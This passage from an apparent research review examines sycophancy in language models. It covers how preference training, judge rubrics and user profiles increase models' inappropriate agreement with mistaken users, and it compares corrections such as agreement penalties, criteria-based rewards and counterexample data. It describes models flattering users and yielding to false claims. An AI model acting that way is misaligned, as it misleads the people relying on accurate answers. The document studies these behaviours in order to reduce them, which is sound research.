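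None of the four studies ran a proper test. Researchers would need to train two copies of one fine-tuned model on the same answer pairs, one using people's choices between the answers and the other using an AI judge's, then compare both copies with the original.

### Different results for the same model

Yang et al. and Blank et al. both tested OLMo 3 immediately before and after preference optimisation. Measured sycophancy rose from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent in one study and from 12 to 32 per cent in the other.

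The objections they used were quite different. Yang and colleagues had users propose a wrong answer, often with made-up support, whereas users in Blank and colleagues' main test only said or implied that the model was wrong. Models give way more easily when they have an alternative to adopt. When Blank and colleagues also tried objections that named a wrong answer, every model gave way more often. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, naming a wrong answer after the model had answered made the later copies switch to it in 61 to 100 per cent of cases. A test that already makes a model give way most of the time is poor at detecting a further increase.

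An overall score can also hide opposite changes. At the preference stage, OLMo 3's rate in the pushback test rose from 46.9 to 53.5 per cent on mathematics but fell from 86.7 to 82.2 per cent on medicine.

The results for Tülu 3 are more consistent. All three groups that tested pushback on factual questions found that preference optimisation made it slightly less likely to give way, even though its agreement with users' opinions rose by 7.2 points. The preference data seem to explain much of the contrast with OLMo 3. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but had the two Qwen models write the answers, the model gave way more than twice as often after preference optimisation as before it.

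Preference optimisation can also change which questions make a model give way, even if the average stays the same, and the model may then give way on more important questions than before. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier copy of a model predicts which moral questions will make the released version give way. They first accounted for how the earlier copy answered without pressure. For Tülu 3, the copy saved after preference optimisation then removed 85 per cent of the remaining prediction error, while a different model built from the same base removed only 19 per cent. Base models usually predicted very little.

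### Supportive rubrics and user profiles

When an AI judge replaces human raters, its instructions can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found that human preference data favored agreement only slightly, tested this with rubrics, the written criteria a judge applies.

The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. A Claude model wrote a rubric for each value from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers paired each rubric with one that favoured the opposite value. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, separately on the judge's scores under each rubric.

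After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on supportive rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88 per cent of tests, compared with 36.93 per cent for those trained on the opposing rubrics. The gap had grown from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 points, and it was still growing. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. With a neutral rubric the rate was 37.89 per cent, so the supportive rubrics raised the rate by about 2 points and the opposing ones lowered it by about 1.

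This shows that a kind-sounding rubric can teach sycophancy, but not how often it does, because the researchers looked for values likely to cause trouble. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. Most of the inappropriate agreement appeared whichever rubric the judge used. Still, hiding the judge from the model would not remove a rubric's bias.

The other experiment involved no training. The researchers gave 14 finished models a one-paragraph profile of a user, followed immediately by a message written to suit that user and invite sycophancy. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Every model became more sycophantic, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

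The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. When that conversation was about science and mathematics, the profile added only 3.87 points. When the conversation was with the same user, the profile added 1.82, perhaps because the conversation had already revealed much of what was in it. These personal conversations increased sycophancy by about 2 points even without a profile.

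Without a profile or earlier conversation, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, 16.6 per cent from those in the middle and 14.0 per cent from those who seemed open to it. If the three groups are the same size, the average is about 22 per cent, and adding a profile increases it by roughly a third. Most of the inappropriate agreement therefore didn't depend on a profile, although the messages also contained some information about the user.

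The experiment used invented users, and real memory features may store less information about people, or less accurate information. It therefore measures how sensitive models are to a profile, not how often profiles increase sycophancy in practice. But it does show that a developer could hide every rater during training and still increase sycophancy later by giving the finished model a profile of its user.

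## Corrections aimed at the shared bias

Removing a bias that all the raters share is harder than hiding individual raters, because somebody usually has to identify the bias first. Developers might then change the raters' choices with new instructions, as the contrast between preference datasets suggests, or describe the fault to the model in a label. Researchers have also tried changing the reward by penalizing agreement, building the reward from named criteria, and retraining the reward model on counterexamples.

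### Charging for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty from their formula for the ideal trained model. On prompts that contain a false claim, the developer replaces the reward r with

r − λA,

where A is again 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, and λ is the size of the penalty. The aim is modest: the trained model should agree with false claims no more often than the starting model did. The smallest penalty that achieves this is

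λ* = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)).

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × r) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. The penalty reduces the weight of every agreeing answer by the same factor, so a tactful one is still favored over a grovelling one. The resulting model is closer to what ordinary training would have produced than any other model that meets the aim.

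If every agreeing answer earns 0.20 points and every correction earns nothing, λ* is 0.20 whatever the optimisation pressure. In the earlier example, where agreeing answers earn 1 point and one correction in 20 earns 3, λ* is about 0.33 at β = 1. It is zero at β = 2 because the excellent corrections then outweigh the agreeing answers without any adjustment.

Nobody can work out a separate λ for every prompt that users might send, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. But agreement can still rise on some prompts while the average stays level. In the earlier mix of prompts, 35 per cent tilt towards agreement by 0.20 points, the rest tilt against it by as much, and the model starts by agreeing 10 per cent of the time. At β = 10, ordinary training raises agreement to 17 per cent. A penalty of about 0.08 brings it back to 10 per cent,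 but the model then agrees 27 per cent of the time on the first group and less than 1 per cent on the second. It would therefore still agree with the misconceptions that appeal most to raters more often than it did before training.

The penalty also depends on a detector for answers that agree with the user. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse a belief by omission. Any detector will make mistakes, and training will favour agreeing answers that it misses. The developer must also know which claims are false, so the penalty, like a label, misses any misconception the developer shares.

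An earlier experiment suggests that a rough detector can still help. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used about 400 labelled answers to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to score sycophancy. They then had a chat model write up to 32 comments on a poem and kept the comment with the highest reward. With the ordinary reward from a model called UltraRM, choosing from more comments widened the gap between praise for poems the user liked and praise for poems the user disliked. When they subtracted a multiple of the probe's sycophancy score from the reward, choosing from more comments narrowed the gap.

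A probe trained only on opinion questions learned to penalise all agreement, even with a user who says the Earth is round, so the researchers added questions with right answers. They did not measure how the penalty affected the model's other abilities. Shapira and colleagues' smallest penalty is meant to limit any harm to those abilities, but it is still untested.

### Rewards built from named criteria

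Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward from parts a developer can inspect. They used an AI model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving needlessly harsh feedback, and kept 89 for their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of an answer's scores on those criteria.

Three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) read the constitution and ranked candidate answers, and a set of weights was then fitted to predict each model's rankings. Although the constitution discourages sycophancy, the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's result shows that written principles alone don't keep a bias out of the ratings, and that named criteria make such a bias easy to find. It isn't evidence about people's tastes,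 because no human rater took part.

Sycophancy is hard to score from one answer, since praise may be deserved. The grader removed the user's opinion from the prompt, got a new answer from the same model and checked whether the verdict had changed. This resembles hiding the rater, but it hides the user's opinion instead, and only for grading.

The researchers then increased the penalty on sycophancy by hand, fine-tuned each model on the answers that scored highest, and asked it to rate texts out of 5 for users who said they liked or disliked the text. As the penalty grew, the gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank for arguments. The penalty also covered "performative independence", a verdict that moves away from the user's view, so a model could not score well just by being contrary.

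They also refitted the weights so that no desirable criterion could have a negative weight and no undesirable one could have a positive weight. This guarantees that the model doesn't directly reward sycophancy, but it allows a weight of zero. The results were qualitatively similar to those without the constraint, with the gap shrinking as the hand-set penalty grew. The constraint is better seen as a safeguard for criteria that nobody thinks to check.

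A second experiment tested a bias that the criteria could not express. The researchers altered a growing share of preferences about job recommendations to follow gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the models trained with them, but the criteria-based rewards passed on little of it, even without the sign constraint. One criterion measured whether a model treated men and women differently, but none could favour the stereotype.

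Like hiding the rater, this correction requires the developer to know little about the bias, and it requires less than the other two corrections do. The developer lists the criteria that should count, so many biases outside the list can't affect the result directly. Some can still affect it through a related criterion. For example, a taste for flattery might raise the weight on showing care for the user's situation.

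The method needs many grades, about 2.35 million for Gemma alone. The models also learned from fixed sets of candidate answers. Reinforcement learning, which lets a model search for new high-scoring answers, might expose gaps in the criteria that this experiment could not.

### Counterexamples for the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues kept an ordinary reward model but changed its training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. The original winner still won, so the new pair taught the reward model that an answer with jargon can lose. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena so the data wouldn't become too unusual.

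Average miscalibration, meaning disagreement with most human raters, fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. The average difference between how often the model and people chose the version with more of a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. But the improvement was uneven:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
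| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

Miscalibration on sycophancy rose because the reward models already chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, and the counterexamples widened that gap.

The measure treats the human majority as correct. It can show that a reward model no longer favors jargon, which people never preferred, but if most people liked flattery, a reward model that stopped rewarding it would score worse. Counterexamples could still reduce a bias that raters share if the developer chose the preferred answers by some other standard, such as a fact-check. The developer would need to know what the bias is and which answers are right. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train an assistant on the corrected rewards, so the effect on a chatbot is unknown.

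### Trading one bias for another

There is reason to want that test. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained the small model Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning against a public reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran each version four times. The penalty shortened the answers, but other things changed as well:

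| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the probability that a right answer is stated with more confidence than a wrong one, so at 0.5 a user could not use stated confidence to tell them apart. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Hedging takes words, and reward models already give lower scores to answers that express doubt, so a model trained to be brief probably drops its caveats first. Some of the lost accuracy may come from shorter answers leaving less room to work things out.

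The experiment penalised length, and the penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave way to users. It therefore doesn't show that a penalty on agreement would create a new bias, though one could. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for the model and the prompt. Penalising either endorsement or length might therefore encourage the other.

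They also prove, more generally, that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because a trained model writes new answers, and how far these differ from the test set depends partly on the model that training started from. Developers can instead train one model on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then compare the two models' answers for quality and for other biases. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed had enough reported evidence to pass this test.

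Detecting side effects also depends on the choice of measures. In the length experiment, trivia accuracy fell by 15 points while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change. Gaebler and colleagues also used MMLU to check for side effects, so the broadly stable scores they found would not rule out a similar loss of trivia accuracy.

### Resisting pressure and resisting evidence

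A model can avoid giving in to mistaken users by never changing its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with two kinds of follow-up. When a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it had answered wrongly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer. A good model would keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

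The researchers used DPO to train four small open models to keep correct answers under pressure. After training, Llama 3.1 8B gave way 32.9 points less often on a fact-checking dataset. But it also corrected its own mistakes 53.7 points less often when it received a reference note, and 48.9 points less often when the user presented the same evidence as a personal view. Across all models and datasets, the models gave way less often after training in 12 of 16 cases. In 9 of those 12, the model became worse at accepting at least one of the two forms of evidence.

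When trained on both skills together, Llama 3.1 gave way 26.4 points less often on the same dataset and became slightly better at using evidence, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Even so, 7 of the 16 cases improved on one measure and got worse on another. The researchers found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why they are hard to separate. However, the evidence in these tests always supported the right answer, so a model that believed every note would have scored perfectly.

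Larger models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four commercial models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer that was right half the time. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time. When it came from a source described as reliable, the figures rose to only 27 per cent for Opus 5 and to 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 is much less sycophantic by the usual measure, but it hardly distinguished a reliable source's suggestion from a user's unsupported one. Warning the models only about deferring to users also reduced their trust in reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87).

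The same study also tested something roughly like hiding the rater. In one version, the researchers told the models that the user would see the answer and might respond. In the other, they said that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same influence in both. This suggests that much factual sycophancy comes from giving the user's claim too much weight as evidence, which would happen no matter who sees the answer. However, in both versions the researchers told the models that only factual correctness would count, so the models didn't have much reason to please the user in either.

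Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's formula penalizes agreement only with false claims, so a model can accept a true correction without penalty. A trained model may still learn the cruder habit of resisting correction in general. A developer can check for that by testing whether the model both rejects false claims and accepts true corrections, and can include examples of justified changes of mind in the training.

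### Using a correction with hidden raters

None of these corrections needs to know who the rater is, so a developer can combine any of them with hiding the rater. The earlier pool of ten raters shows why that might be worthwhile. There, a correction has quality 3 and agreement has quality 2, but the tenth rater adds 15 points for agreement. Suppose that the developer subtracts 0.6 points from every agreeing answer:

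| | Model knows the rater | Rater hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Corrects nine, flatters one; average quality 2.9 | Agrees with all ten; average quality 2 |
| Penalty of 0.6 | Corrects nine, flatters one; average quality 2.9 | Corrects all ten; average quality 3 |

If the model can recognise the tenth rater, agreement still earns 16.4 points from that person, against 3 for a correction. If it cannot, agreement earns an average of 2.9 points, less than the 3 for a correction. When raters are hidden, the penalty only has to exceed agreement's average advantage of 0.5 points. To protect the tenth rater from a model that recognises them, the penalty would have to exceed 14 points, which would make every mistake by the agreement detector very damaging.
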